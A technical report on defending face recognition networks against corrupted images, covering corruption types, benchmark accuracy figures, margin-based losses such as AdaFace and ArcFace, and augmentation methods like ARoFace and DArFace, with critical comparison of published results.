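# Defending face recognition against corrupted images: augmentation, restoration and test-time adaptation

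## How face recognition works and how corrupted images degrade it

Face recognition is the automatic matching of people by images of their faces. People use it to unlock phones, shops and banks use it to check customers, and police use it to search surveillance footage. In verification, a system decides whether two images show the same person; in identification, it looks for one person among many enrolled people. The image being checked is called the probe, the set of enrolled people is the gallery, and the stored numerical record of one enrolled person is a template.

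Current face recognition systems use deep neural networks, and on standard collections of clear photographs they make the right decision more than 99% of the time. Their accuracy falls, sometimes almost to the level of guessing, when an image is noisy, blurred, low in contrast, heavily compressed or partly covered. Such changes, which alter the image but not the person's identity, are called corruptions. Engineers can respond by training the network on corrupted faces, cleaning the image before recognition, or adjusting the network to the images it receives in use.

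### From photograph to decision

The survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (Li, Flynn and colleagues, 2018) describes four steps in face recognition: detection, alignment, feature extraction and matching. A detector finds the face in the photograph and draws a box around it. An alignment program then locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales the crop to put these landmarks in standard positions. The recognition network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers. The matching step compares this embedding with another.

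A bad image can cause errors in face detection and landmark finding, which then carry into recognition. Li and colleagues report that good detectors do well on faces larger than about 20 × 20 pixels, but they expect most landmark finders to fail on low-quality faces because developers trained them on sharp ones. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) finds that two widely used recognition networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, are very accurate on tight face crops but noticeably worse on full 250 × 250 photographs that include the background. A misplaced face box therefore reduces accuracy even if the pixels inside it are clean.

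For the comparison, most systems use the angle between two embeddings z₁ and z₂:

cosine similarity = (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖), and cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

The system declares a match when the distance falls below a threshold. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs (two images of different people) that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine pairs (two images of the same person) that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false non-match rate but raises the false match rate.

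### How a network learns to make embeddings

During training the network has an extra final layer, an identity classifier, with one weight vector for each person in the training set. Training moves the embedding of each image towards the weight vector of the right person and away from the others. If θ is the angle between an embedding and the right weight vector, an ordinary loss is small once cos θ comfortably exceeds the cosines for everyone else, which leaves the images of one person loosely scattered. Margin-based losses reduce this scatter by lowering the right person's score during training. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) compares the main versions: SphereFace replaces cos θ with cos(mθ), CosFace with cos θ − m, and ArcFace with cos(θ + m), where m is the margin. For an embedding 40° from its own weight vector, an ArcFace margin of 0.5 radians (about 29°) increases the angle used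 in the loss to 69°, which lowers the cosine from 0.77 to 0.36. Training then has to pull the embedding much closer to the weight vector before the loss is small.

AdaFace varies the margin with image quality. Kim and colleagues observe that some training images are too degraded to contain any identity information. A loss that concentrates on hard examples will concentrate on these, and the network can then lower its loss only by exploiting irrelevant features such as clothing colour or resolution. To estimate quality with little compute, they use the length of the embedding before normalisation, which correlated at 0.52 with a standard image-quality score in their test. AdaFace emphasises hard examples when the embedding is long, which suggests a good image, and easier ones when it is short.

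After training, engineers remove the identity classifier, because most of the people the system is used on were not in the training set and the classifier's labels would not apply to them. The remaining network maps an image to a vector. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services*, point out that removing the classifier also hinders most test-time adaptation methods, because they need class predictions.

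### Corruptions and severity levels

The synthetic corruptions in most face recognition experiments come from object recognition research. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet collection of object photographs, each at five severity levels. Three of these types illustrate how such corruptions work, where x is the clean image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and x' is the corrupted one.

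Additive noise changes an image x to x' = x + n, where the entries of n are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The result is then clipped to the range 0 to 1. In the usual settings, σ rises from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.38 at level 5.

Blur is a convolution, x' = k ∗ x, that replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by the kernel k. For defocus blur, the kernel is a disk whose radius grows from 3 to 10 pixels. On a face crop 112 pixels wide, a common input size, a disk of radius 10 averages over nearly a fifth of the image's width.

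The contrast corruption is x' = c(x − m) + m, where m is the image's own mean and c takes the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 at the five levels. YAMLE, a software library that adapts the original ImageNet-C code, computes m separately for each colour channel. The formula pulls every pixel towards the mean. At level 5, the 256 brightness steps of an ordinary image shrink to about 13, and the picture looks like an almost flat grey patch. Dividing each pixel's difference from m by c would restore the original, apart from what rounding destroys. Noise cannot be reversed this way because its random values, n, are unknown.

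Severity levels are program settings and make poor units of measurement. In the YAMLE code, level 5 Gaussian noise has σ = 0.38 for images wider than 64 pixels, 0.18 for images exactly 64 pixels wide, and 0.10 for images 32 pixels wide or less. Level 3 fog and level 3 blur also have no common scale. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) cautions that the same nominal level may affect different models differently.

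Natural corruptions do not depend on the network, so Hendrycks and Dietterich measure robustness to them as average accuracy over a set of corruptions. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular network fail, so the measure of robustness is worst-case accuracy within a size limit.

### Measuring the damage and the repair

Most of the experiments use Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, with a fixed list of 6,000 pairs for verification. The list is divided into ten folds, each with 300 genuine and 300 impostor pairs, according to *TEMPER* (2026). Researchers choose the threshold that works best on nine folds, measure accuracy on the tenth, repeat this for every fold and average the results, as described in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*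 (2025).

The classes in this protocol are equal in size, so guessing scores 50%, and an accuracy of 60% means that the system has lost most of its ability to tell people apart. Running the protocol on corrupted pairs also adjusts the threshold to the corruption, which helps the system. A deployed system doesn't get this help because its operator set the threshold beforehand.

To compare defences across corruptions of unequal strength, it is useful to ask what part of the damage a defence repairs:

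share of loss recovered = (defended − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose a network scores 99% on clean images and 79% on blurred ones, and a defence raises the blurred score to 94%. The defence has recovered 15 of the 20 points lost to blur, or 75% of the loss. If it had instead lowered the blurred score to 75%, the recovered share would be −20%. This measure is misleading when the loss is tiny. If accuracy falls only from 99.5% to 99.0%, a defence that recovers half the loss has gained a quarter of a point, which is 15 of the 6,000 pairs in LFW.

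### What corruption costs undefended networks

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2025) is the broadest test of undefended networks used in this report. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) The benchmark has 20 corruptions at five levels each. They include most of the ImageNet-C corruptions and some chosen with faces in mind, such as random occlusion, which covers 5% to 25% of the image with ellipses. The corruptions were applied to LFW and two other collections, and the corrupted version of LFW is called "LFW-C". A separate part of the benchmark covers changes in appearance such as age, pose and make-up.

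The test covered 19 openly available models. Eight are well-known published systems, six share one loss function but differ in architecture, ranging from 1.2 million to 40 million parameters, and five share one architecture but differ in the loss. On clean LFW, the 19 models score between 98.2% and 99.8%. Averaged over all corruptions and levels, they score between 84.6% (SphereFace) and 95.2% (AdaFace). Even AdaFace, the most accurate on corrupted images, goes from about 10 errors on the 6,000 clean pairs to an average of about 290 on the same pairs after corruption.

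Accuracy varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. The figures below are the LFW-C accuracies of the weakest and strongest of the 19 models on each corruption, averaged over the five levels.

| Corruption | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 59.5 (ShuffleNet) | 88.9 (ArcFace) |
| Shot noise | 70.2 (SphereFace) | 93.0 (ArcFace) |
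| Gaussian noise | 73.1 (SphereFace) | 93.2 (ArcFace) |
| Facial distortion | 79.6 (SphereFace) | 95.3 (AdaFace) |
| Defocus blur | 79.7 (SphereFace) | 94.3 (FaceNet) |
| Fog | 83.6 (MobileNet) | 93.4 (ElasticFace) |
| Low contrast | 83.8 (ShuffleNet-v2) | 99.1 (AdaFace) |
| Random occlusion | 86.1 (SphereFace) | 98.4 (AdaFace) |
| JPEG compression | 95.4 (SphereFace) | 99.5 (ElasticFace) |
| Colour shift | 97.1 (SphereFace) | 99.8 (AdaFace) |

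Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, does the most harm. Kang and colleagues give its density as 0.01% to 0.5% of pixels, but these numbers are probably fractions, which would make the true range 1% to 50%. A density of 0.5% would change only about 63 pixels in a 112 × 112 crop, and the related impulse noise does less harm even at densities of 3% to 27%.

JPEG compression is nearly harmless, even at severe settings (quality 25 down to 7 on a scale of 100). Most models lose about a point or less, and SphereFace, the worst affected, loses 2.8. Compression mainly discards fine detail, whereas noise adds fine detail unrelated to the face. Kang and colleagues attribute the damage from noise partly to models relying too much on high-frequency patterns in the image. The contrast between the two corruptions suggests that false detail hurts these networks far more than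 missing detail, at least up to a point.

Defocus blur is one of the more serious corruptions in the *OODFace* results. Accuracy under it ranges from 79.7% to 94.3%, and AdaFace falls from 99.8% to 87.3%, about the same as under Gaussian noise. These results contradict the paper's text, which lists defocus blur among the sensor corruptions that barely affect most models.

Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of robustness to corruption. TopoFR, a 2024 system, scores 99.8% on clean images and averages 92.5% on corrupted ones, while the older ArcFace model scores 99.5% and averages 95.2%. Size does not help much either. Among the models that share one loss function, the smallest network, MobileFace, has the best corrupted average at 91.5%, just ahead of a ResNet50 with more than thirty times as many parameters.

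The loss function cannot fully explain why some networks handle noise better than others. Kang and colleagues credit ArcFace's lead on noise to its angular margin loss, but ArcFace-IR, a second network in their comparison trained with the same loss, reaches only 87.1% on Gaussian noise against ArcFace's 93.2%, and 74.5% on salt-and-pepper noise against 88.9%. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, and the benchmark does not separate these factors, so it is unclear what makes a network robust.

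One limit of the design flatters all 19 models. Kang and colleagues aligned the clean faces first and corrupted them afterwards, so no open model ever had to find a face in a corrupted photograph. (The three commercial services that they tested did have to, and often reported that there was no face.)

Averaging over five levels also hides how accuracy declines from one level to the next. Seo and colleagues report results at each level for a large TopoFR network, which scores 99.8% on clean LFW.

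| LFW accuracy (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 97.6 | 66.6 |
| Defocus blur | 99.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 | 82.9 | 73.0 |
| Speckle noise | 99.7 | 99.3 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 80.7 |

Low contrast has almost no effect until level 4, then lowers accuracy by 31 points in one step. Defocus blur starts to lower accuracy noticeably at level 3. An average over levels therefore mixes conditions where there is nothing to repair with conditions where the network has nearly stopped working, so a defence that helps a lot at level 5 could look mediocre on average. Accuracy falls further on harder collections of faces. On AgeDB-30, whose pairs show people at ages 30 years apart, level 5 defocus blur reduces the same network's accuracy to 54.5%, within five points of guessing. Several values recur to the second decimal across different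 face collections, which looks like a copying error, so individual entries deserve some caution, but the steep fall at the upper levels appears in all six collections.

Later tests show the same pattern, though they cover fewer types of corruption. *FaceMoE* (2026) presents a network for low-resolution faces that routes each image among several specialised sub-networks, and tests it with corrupted probes and a clean gallery. Accuracy on LFW is 99.7% under mild Gaussian blur (a standard deviation of 1) and 99.6% under JPEG compression at quality 30. Heavy blur (a standard deviation of 5) lowers it to 76.5%, and accuracy on AgeDB-30 to 55.9%, so even a network designed for poor images shows the same sharp drop. The newest dataset in this area, *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026), consists of surveillance images, and the paper describes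 real degradations as much more complicated and unpredictable than synthetic ones. It measures identification and does not yet include verification error rates, so its results cannot be compared directly with those on LFW-C.

### Two ways for embeddings to fail

Face verification works because the embeddings of genuine pairs (two images of the same person) lie close together and those of impostor pairs (images of different people) lie far apart, with little overlap between the two ranges of distance. Corruption can destroy this separation by moving genuine pairs as far apart as impostor pairs, or by moving all faces so close together that impostor pairs are as close as genuine ones. An accuracy figure alone does not show how the embeddings have changed.

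As a simple model, suppose that two clean images of one person have a cosine similarity of 0.7, images of different people have a similarity of 0, and the system accepts any pair with a distance (one minus the similarity) below 0.6. Clean genuine pairs are then at distance 0.3 and impostor pairs at distance 1, so the system is always right.

Now suppose corruption adds to each embedding a component twice as long as the embedding itself. In the first case, the added component points in a different direction for every image, at right angles to everything else. The similarity of each pair falls to a fifth of its old value. Genuine pairs are then 0.86 apart and impostor pairs are still 1 apart, so the system rejects everybody. In the second case, the added component is the same for every image, as if the network were responding to the greyness or the noise and hardly to the face. Similarity rises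 from 0 to 0.8 for impostor pairs and to 0.94 for genuine pairs. The distances fall to 0.20 and 0.06, so the system accepts everybody.

In both cases, the gap between genuine and impostor pairs shrinks from 0.7 to 0.14. Real distances vary from pair to pair, so with a gap this narrow the two groups overlap. The LFW protocol picks a fresh threshold each time, so it could report the same mediocre accuracy for both. But for the operator of a door lock, the faults are opposite, because drift keeps the owner out while collapse lets strangers in.

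Whether a given corruption causes collapse or drift has to be measured, though the formulas offer some guidance. As c approaches zero, the contrast corruption turns every photograph into a flat patch of its own mean colour, so the inputs become alike and should cause collapse. Independent noise makes every input different and might cause drift, but a network can also respond to the noise in much the same way for every face, which would cause collapse instead. Kim and colleagues found that poor images tend to yield short embeddings, so length could serve as a warning sign. The cosine formula divides the length away, however, so the comparison treats a vector with almost no information about identity the same way as a good one.

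The effect of corruption also depends on whether it affects one image in the pair or both. Kang and colleagues describe applying their corruptions to the whole of LFW, which implies that both images are corrupted. At a border gate or on a phone, the template usually comes from a clean photograph and only the probe is corrupted. In the simple model, a shared component raises the similarity between two images only if both contain it. When only the probe is corrupted, genuine similarity falls from 0.7 to 0.31 and impostor similarity stays at 0, so corruption that would cause false matches if it affected both images instead causes the system to reject the genuine user.

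## Training on corrupted faces

The most direct defence against corrupted images is to train the network on them. Public training collections hold mostly clear photographs, and large labelled collections of poor ones are scarce because they are expensive to gather and raise privacy problems. Researchers therefore corrupt clear photographs themselves, a practice called augmentation. This can slow training, but the finished network needs no extra computation to run.

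### The training loop

A network learns from small batches of aligned face images, each labelled with the person it shows. With augmentation, one training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images x with their identity labels y.
2. For each image, decide at random, with probability p, whether to corrupt it.
3. If so, draw a type of corruption c and a strength s, and replace x with the corrupted image T(x; c, s).
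4. Leave the label y as it was.
5. Compute the margin-based loss L over the batch and change the network's weights slightly to lower it.

The program makes new draws every time it returns to a photograph, so over 25 or so passes through the data the network sees the same face clean and in several corrupted versions. If f is the network, the loop looks for the weights that minimise

E_xy [ (1 − p) · L(f(x), y) + p · E_cs L(f(T(x; c, s)), y) ],

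where E_xy is the average over training images and E_cs the average over corruptions and strengths. The second average covers only the corruptions that the engineer listed, in the proportions that the engineer chose. Nothing in the formula rewards good behaviour on any other corruption.

The identity loss connects a corrupted image to its clean original only indirectly, through the weight vector of the person in both. Many methods add a term that connects them directly:

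total loss = identity loss + λ · (1 − cos(f(T(x)), f(x))).

The added term is zero when the corrupted and clean embeddings point the same way, and λ sets its weight. In consistency training, one network produces both embeddings. In distillation, a "teacher" network already trained on clean images produces the clean embedding, and a "student" network learns to reproduce it from the corrupted copy. The term cannot be used alone, because it would also be zero for a network that gave every face the same embedding.

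### When the corruption removes the person

Object recognition tolerates strong augmentation because a badly blurred dog is still recognisably a dog. Face recognition tolerates less because it relies on finer details. MS1MV2, a common training dataset, has 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people, many of whom differ only in small details. If a corruption erases those details, the image still clearly shows a face but can no longer be matched to a particular person, so its identity label becomes noise.

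In the extreme case, the contrast corruption, nearly identical grey patches carry 85,000 different labels, so the network can reduce the identity loss only by memorising accidental traces. A consistency term instead teaches the network to map every unreadable face to the same point, and different people begin to match. This happens because, when the corrupted images of many people look alike, the output closest on average to their clean embeddings is the mean direction of those embeddings.

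AdaFace, the quality-dependent loss from 2022, reduces the influence of training images that are both hard and poor. Kim and colleagues start from the gradient, which determines how strongly each image pulls on the network's weights. It contains the factor

g = (P − 1) · ∂F/∂cos θ,

where P is the probability that the network gives to the right person, θ is the angle between the embedding and that person's weight vector, and F is the right person's score after the margin. With CosFace, the derivative is a constant s (usually 64), so all badly misclassified images pull about equally hard. With ArcFace it is s(cos m + sin m · cot θ), which falls as θ grows. ArcFace therefore plays down very hard images, including the readable ones from which the network could learn most.

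AdaFace makes this emphasis depend on q, a quality score between −1 and 1 computed from the length of the embedding z:

F = s · [cos(θ − mq) − m(q + 1)], with q = h(‖z‖ − μ)/σ, clipped to the range −1 to 1.

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the embedding lengths. Kim and colleagues set m = 0.4 and h = 0.33. With that h, q reaches its limits only when an embedding is about three standard deviations shorter or longer than average. The formula becomes ArcFace at q = −1 and CosFace at q = 0, and the angular margin changes sign at q = 1.

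Suppose the network misclassifies two images, an easier one at 60° from the right weight vector and a harder one at 85°. If both have very short embeddings (q = −1), the derivative is 1.15s for the easier image and 0.96s for the harder one, so the easier image has more influence. If both have very long embeddings (q = 1), the derivatives are 0.70s and 0.89s, and the harder image has more influence. Kim and colleagues treat q as a constant when computing gradients, so that training does not lower the loss by shortening the embeddings.

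They tested the interaction with augmentation directly, using a ResNet50 network and the full MS1MV2 collection. Their augmentations were blacking out everything outside a random rectangular crop, shrinking and re-enlarging the image, and randomly changing its colour and brightness. The comparison loss was CurricularFace, which gives hard images more weight as training goes on, whatever their quality. In the results below, the clean score is the mean accuracy on five collections of good-quality photographs. The other score is the mean identification rate on IJB-S, a set of 350 surveillance videos of 202 people.

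| Augmentation probability p | CurricularFace, clean (%) | AdaFace, clean (%) | CurricularFace, IJB-S (%) | AdaFace, IJB-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.85 | 96.72 | 41.00 | 40.95 |
| 0.2 | 96.75 | 96.88 | 40.84 | 41.82 |
| 0.3 | 96.59 | 96.78 | 40.58 | 41.93 |

Without augmentation, AdaFace is no better than CurricularFace. Augmentation helps AdaFace and hurts CurricularFace, particularly on surveillance video, so the benefit comes from combining AdaFace with augmentation. The effects are small. At p = 0.2, AdaFace gains 0.9 points on IJB-S and CurricularFace loses 0.2. Kim and colleagues report one figure per setting and no measure of how much results vary between training runs. However, augmentation improves AdaFace and worsens CurricularFace at both values of p, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

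Embedding length seems to indicate which images are corrupted. In a sample of 1,536 training images, about 62% of those with shorter embeddings had at least one augmentation, compared with 38.5% of those with longer ones. In a smaller experiment, replacing the length with a standard image-quality score lowered the IJB-S average from 35.4% to 34.6%. This comparison was unfair, however, because Kim and colleagues computed the quality score before augmentation, so it could not reflect the damage.

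### Lowering the resolution

Shrinking a face and enlarging it again is the simplest augmentation for surveillance images, where faces are often tiny. In the best controlled study of it, *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) trained EdgeFace-S, a compact network with 3.65 million parameters, from scratch on several versions of the same 4.2 million images. One version was clean at 112 × 112 pixels. For each of the others, they shrank every image to a fixed width (56, 28 or 14 pixels) and enlarged it back to 112. This corresponds to p = 1 with a single strength, and everything else stayed the same. Training was stable for only 4 of the 12 combinations of size and resizing method.

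The first tests used three standard collections, including LFW and AgeDB-30, with one image in each pair reduced to 56, 28, 14 or 7 pixels. The network trained on clean images averaged 78.9% accuracy on these pairs, against 96.8% when both images were clean. Training at 56 pixels raised the average to 80.3%, recovering 8% of the lost accuracy, and training at 28 pixels raised it to 80.7%, recovering 11%. Adding distillation from a clean-image teacher at 28 pixels raised it to 82.2%, recovering 19%. These averages include faces 7 pixels wide, which hold too little detail for any training to help much.

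The ranking changed on TinyFace, which contains 169,403 real low-quality images of 5,139 people. Its faces average about 20 by 16 pixels. These images have no clean versions, so the share of loss recovered can't be calculated. The usual measure is instead the rank-1 rate, the share of probes whose most similar gallery image shows the right person. Training at 56 pixels raised this rate from 59.7% to 61.4%, while training at 28 pixels, the best setting on synthetic images, lowered it to 57.2%.

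Luevano and colleagues conclude that the best degradation for synthetic tests is the worst for real images, and they blame mainly the difference between artificial shrinking and real optics. Their own results make this less certain. When they prepared the TinyFace images with a different alignment method, the same 28-pixel network scored 55.7%, above the baseline's 54.5%, and another 28-pixel variant scored highest, at 56.4%. The harm from training at 28 pixels therefore depends on the aligner, while the gain at 56 pixels was 1.7 points with both methods. Changing the aligner had a larger effect than training at either resolution, moving the unmodified baseline by more than five points.

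Distillation lost its advantage on the real images. At 56 pixels, the distilled network's mean average precision, a measure of how high the right person's images rank, was 49.0, slightly below the 49.3 of the network trained only on augmented images. Luevano and colleagues suggest that training the distilled network to match embeddings of sharp faces helps when the test images are sharp faces that have been artificially shrunk, but hurts when they come from a different source.

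Imitating real cameras more elaborately did no better than shrinking the images. One of their networks trained on images that had passed through a random sequence of blur, resizing, noise and JPEG compression, often twice. Its rank-1 rate on TinyFace was 61.4%, the same as the 56-pixel network's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the corruption, because this network also had a different first layer and took 32 × 32-pixel images.

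Augmentation also affected demographic groups unequally. Luevano and colleagues set a threshold for each network on a separate collection, then counted false matches on clean photographs from four groups. For African faces, the false match rate was 0.74% after clean training, 1.10% after training at 56 pixels and 1.37% after training at 28 pixels. The rate also rose for Asian and Indian faces, but fell from 0.07% to 0.03% or less for Caucasian faces. The counts are small (0.03% is about one pair in 3,000). At other test resolutions the gap between groups sometimes narrowed, but augmentation did not reduce it consistently, even though it raised average accuracy.

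### Learned degradations and simulated turbulence

Another approach is to learn what poor images look like from real examples. In 2022, Liu and colleagues introduced a controllable face synthesis model (CFSM), a generative adversarial network in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot easily tell from real ones. According to *CATFace* (Alipour Talemi, Kashiani and Nasrabadi, 2024), the generator learns the main ways that style varies across an unlabelled collection of target images. It can then give clean training faces the same noise, low resolution and motion blur. During training, feedback from the recognition network controls how much each face is degraded.

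The gain from CFSM is modest. Ebrahimi Saadabadi, Rahimi Malakshan and colleagues (*ARoFace*, 2024) ran its published code with ArcFace on MS1MV2 and tested the result on IJB-C, a mixed-quality collection of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people. At a threshold that accepts 0.01% of impostor pairs, the system accepted 96.6% of genuine pairs, against 95.7% for plain ArcFace. Kim and colleagues report 96.0% for plain ArcFace on the same test, which would reduce the gain from 0.9 to 0.6 percentage points. The method also needs a collection of target images in advance, and a generator that redraws a face can change whose face it is.

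Alipour Talemi and colleagues combined CFSM with a simulator of atmospheric turbulence, which bends light on its way to a distant camera, blurring and warping the image. Turbulence strength is the ratio D/r₀, where D is the diameter of the camera's aperture and r₀ is roughly the width over which the air leaves the light undisturbed. They drew ratios between 0.25 and 2 for training. In each batch, half the low-quality copies came from the turbulence simulator and half from CFSM.

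Their distillation term compares the network's internal attention, the weights with which it combines information from different parts of the face. If A is the output of the attention layer, V the regional features that enter it, and the labels "low" and "high" stand for the corrupted and clean versions of a face, the term is

2 − cos(A_low, A_high) − cos(V_low, V_high).

The network produces both versions itself, without a separate teacher. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the feature vectors. Their length reflects image quality, so a term that also forced the lengths to match would train the network to treat poor images as good ones.

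An ablation on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, separates the two ingredients. The figures are the shares of genuine pairs accepted.

| Training | Clean CelebA (%) | Distorted CelebA (%) | Share of loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 92.64 | 89.16 | 0 |
| With augmentation | 92.83 | 90.36 | 34 |
| With augmentation and distillation of features | 93.05 | 90.73 | 45 |
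| With augmentation and distillation of attention | 93.26 | 91.43 | 65 |

Augmentation recovers about a third of the loss, and attention distillation recovers nearly another third, with a slight improvement on clean images. When Alipour Talemi and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with ordinary distance, the score on distorted images fell from 91.4% to 90.9%.

These conditions are favourable, because the distorted test images came from the same two generators as the training images and the distortion lowered the undefended network's score by only 3.5 points. It is also unclear which threshold the ablation used. The ablation reports 93.26% for the final version at a false match rate of 0.01%, but elsewhere the paper gives that score at a rate of 1%, and 90.51% at 0.01%. On TinyFace the advantage nearly disappears, with a rank-1 rate of 68.5% for the distilled network and 68.2% for AdaFace.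 AdaFace already includes augmentation, and the two networks differ in architecture, so even this small difference has several possible causes.

### Misaligned and warped faces

Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues treat misalignment, which occurs when landmark detectors fail on poor images, as a separate kind of corruption. They slightly shifted, rotated and rescaled the aligned test images of IJB-C and measured the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.01%. ArcFace's share fell from 96.8% to 68.9%, and AdaFace's from 97.1% to 19.1%. Training on crops and reduced resolution did not protect AdaFace, perhaps because Kim and colleagues designed their crops to preserve the alignment exactly.

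ARoFace, their defence, searches for the misalignment that gives the current network most trouble. The transformation has a rotation angle, a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a scale, together written ψ. Each training step begins with random values and improves them a few times by

ψ ← proj[ψ + α · sign(∇_ψ L(f(T_ψ(x)), y))].

The gradient gives the direction to change each value to raise the loss, and α is the step size. The function proj keeps the change small by limiting the total movement of the five facial landmarks. A limit on pixel differences would not work, since moving a picture by one pixel can alter many pixel values without making the face harder to recognise. The network then trains on both the original and the misaligned images. Because the method only moves pixels, it cannot redraw the face as someone else's. It also trains about 25% faster than CFSM and uses 35% less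 memory.

On the misaligned images, ArcFace with ARoFace accepted 84.5% of genuine pairs, recovering 56% of the loss from misalignment, and AdaFace with ARoFace accepted 64.5%, recovering 58%. An ablation on TinyFace compared the transformations, using a network trained on the older CASIA-WebFace collection. The rank-1 rate was 54.5% with no transformations, 57.3% with rotation alone, 58.0% with shifts alone, 59.7% with scaling alone and 65.3% with all of them. Part of the benefit of scaling may come from reduced resolution, since shrinking a face discards detail.

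The search's contribution is less clear. Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues report that random transformations also help on TinyFace but, unlike the searched ones, sharply lower accuracy on IJB-B (a smaller predecessor of IJB-C) and IJB-C. Yet they give the step size α as a random number with mean zero. Taken literally, this would make half the steps reduce the loss, and the search would move at random. Either the printed setting is wrong or something other than the search explains the difference.

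*DArFace* (Gulshad and Aldahlawi, 2025) adds local warping to imitate lens distortion, motion blur and small facial movements. It leaves 75% of the images in each batch clean, applies shifts, rotations and scaling to 15%, and applies the local warp to 10%. A consistency term, 1 − cos(f(x_global), f(x_local)), pulls the embeddings of the two kinds of altered image closer together.

With clean training on MS1MV2, the TinyFace rank-1 rate was 63.2%. It rose to 66.9% with geometric transformations, to 67.5% with the consistency term added, and to 68.2% with ordinary crops, low resolution and colour changes added as well. The steps were of similar size on MS1MV3, a cleaned-up version of the same collection. Most of the gain comes from the geometric transformations, and the consistency term adds 0.6 points.

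The local warp seems to contribute almost nothing. Gulshad and Aldahlawi report 66.7% on MS1MV2 and 68.5% on MS1MV3 for ARoFace, which has no local warp, and 66.9% and 68.3% for their method without the consistency term. The printed formula may explain why. It displaces a point by at most α/(σ√(2π)), which is 0.005 of a pixel at the stated limits (α no more than 0.25, σ at least 20). If they ran the formula as printed, the smooth warp would be invisible, leaving only the random movement of three control points.

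Gulshad and Aldahlawi also shrank the images in the standard clean collections. At 16 × 16 pixels, ArcFace scored 91.7% on LFW and DArFace scored 95.1%, recovering 42% of the accuracy ArcFace had lost to the shrinking. On AgeDB-30, the recovery was 17%. At 8 × 8 pixels, it fell to 6% on LFW and 3% on AgeDB-30. Warping probably contributed little to the recovery, because the full version of DArFace also trains on low-resolution images. ARoFace, which does not, scored 91.4% on LFW at 16 × 16 pixels, no better than ArcFace.

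### How much the augmentation itself contributes

Published comparisons often change the loss, the network or the training data along with the augmentation. The table gives TinyFace rank-1 rates with and without each method and lists what else differed.

| Augmentation | Training data | Without (%) | With (%) | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, 56 pixels (Luevano and colleagues) | WebFace4M | 59.7 | 61.4 | None |
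| Misalignment (Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues) | CASIA-WebFace | 54.5 | 65.3 | None reported |
| Misalignment, same method | MS1MV3 | 63.8 | 67.5 | Baseline probably another team's model |
| Misalignment, same method | WebFace4M | 71.1 | 73.8 | Baseline probably another team's model |
| Misalignment, with AdaFace loss | WebFace12M | 72.3 | 74.0 | Baseline probably another team's model |
| Misalignment and warping (Gulshad and Aldahlawi) | MS1MV2 | 63.2 | 66.9 | None reported |
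| Learned degradations (CFSM) | MS1MV2 | 63.2 | 64.7 | Different training code |
| Crops, resolution and colour (Kim and colleagues) | MS1MV2 | 63.7 | 68.2 | Loss function |
| Turbulence and CFSM (Alipour Talemi and colleagues) | MS1MV2 | 68.2 | 68.5 | Distillation and architecture; baseline already augmented |

Comparisons that change only the augmentation show a gain of 2 to 4 points on large modern training sets. The exception is CASIA-WebFace, where misalignment training adds 11 points. The same method adds 3.7 points on MS1MV3, 2.7 on WebFace4M and, with the AdaFace loss, 1.7 on WebFace12M. Augmentation seems to help less as the training data improve. Plain ArcFace trained on WebFace4M reaches 71.1%, well above AdaFace trained with augmentation on MS1MV2, so the data can also matter more than the method. WebFace4M has fewer images than MS1MV2 but more than twice as many people, 205,000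 against 85,000.

Results on surveillance video were similar. On IJB-S, Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues matched video frames against several good photographs of each person. With WebFace4M as training data, misalignment training raised ArcFace's rank-1 rate from 70.3% to 71.7%. When both probe and gallery came from surveillance video, the rate rose only from 32.1% to 33.0%, though the AdaFace version trained on WebFace12M gained 3.8 points in the same test.

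Results on IJB-C are too inconsistent between papers to rank the methods. Kim and colleagues and Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues both report that ArcFace trained on WebFace4M accepts 97.2% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.01%, while Gulshad and Aldahlawi report 95.7%. Their method reaches 96.8%, which is clearly better than their baseline but still below the other two papers' result for ArcFace without any augmentation. The ARoFace results also probably contain a copying error, because three IJB-C figures are identical to the second decimal for two different training sets. Differences between training runs and evaluation code are evidently as large as the effects being studied, so only comparisons within a single experiment are informative.

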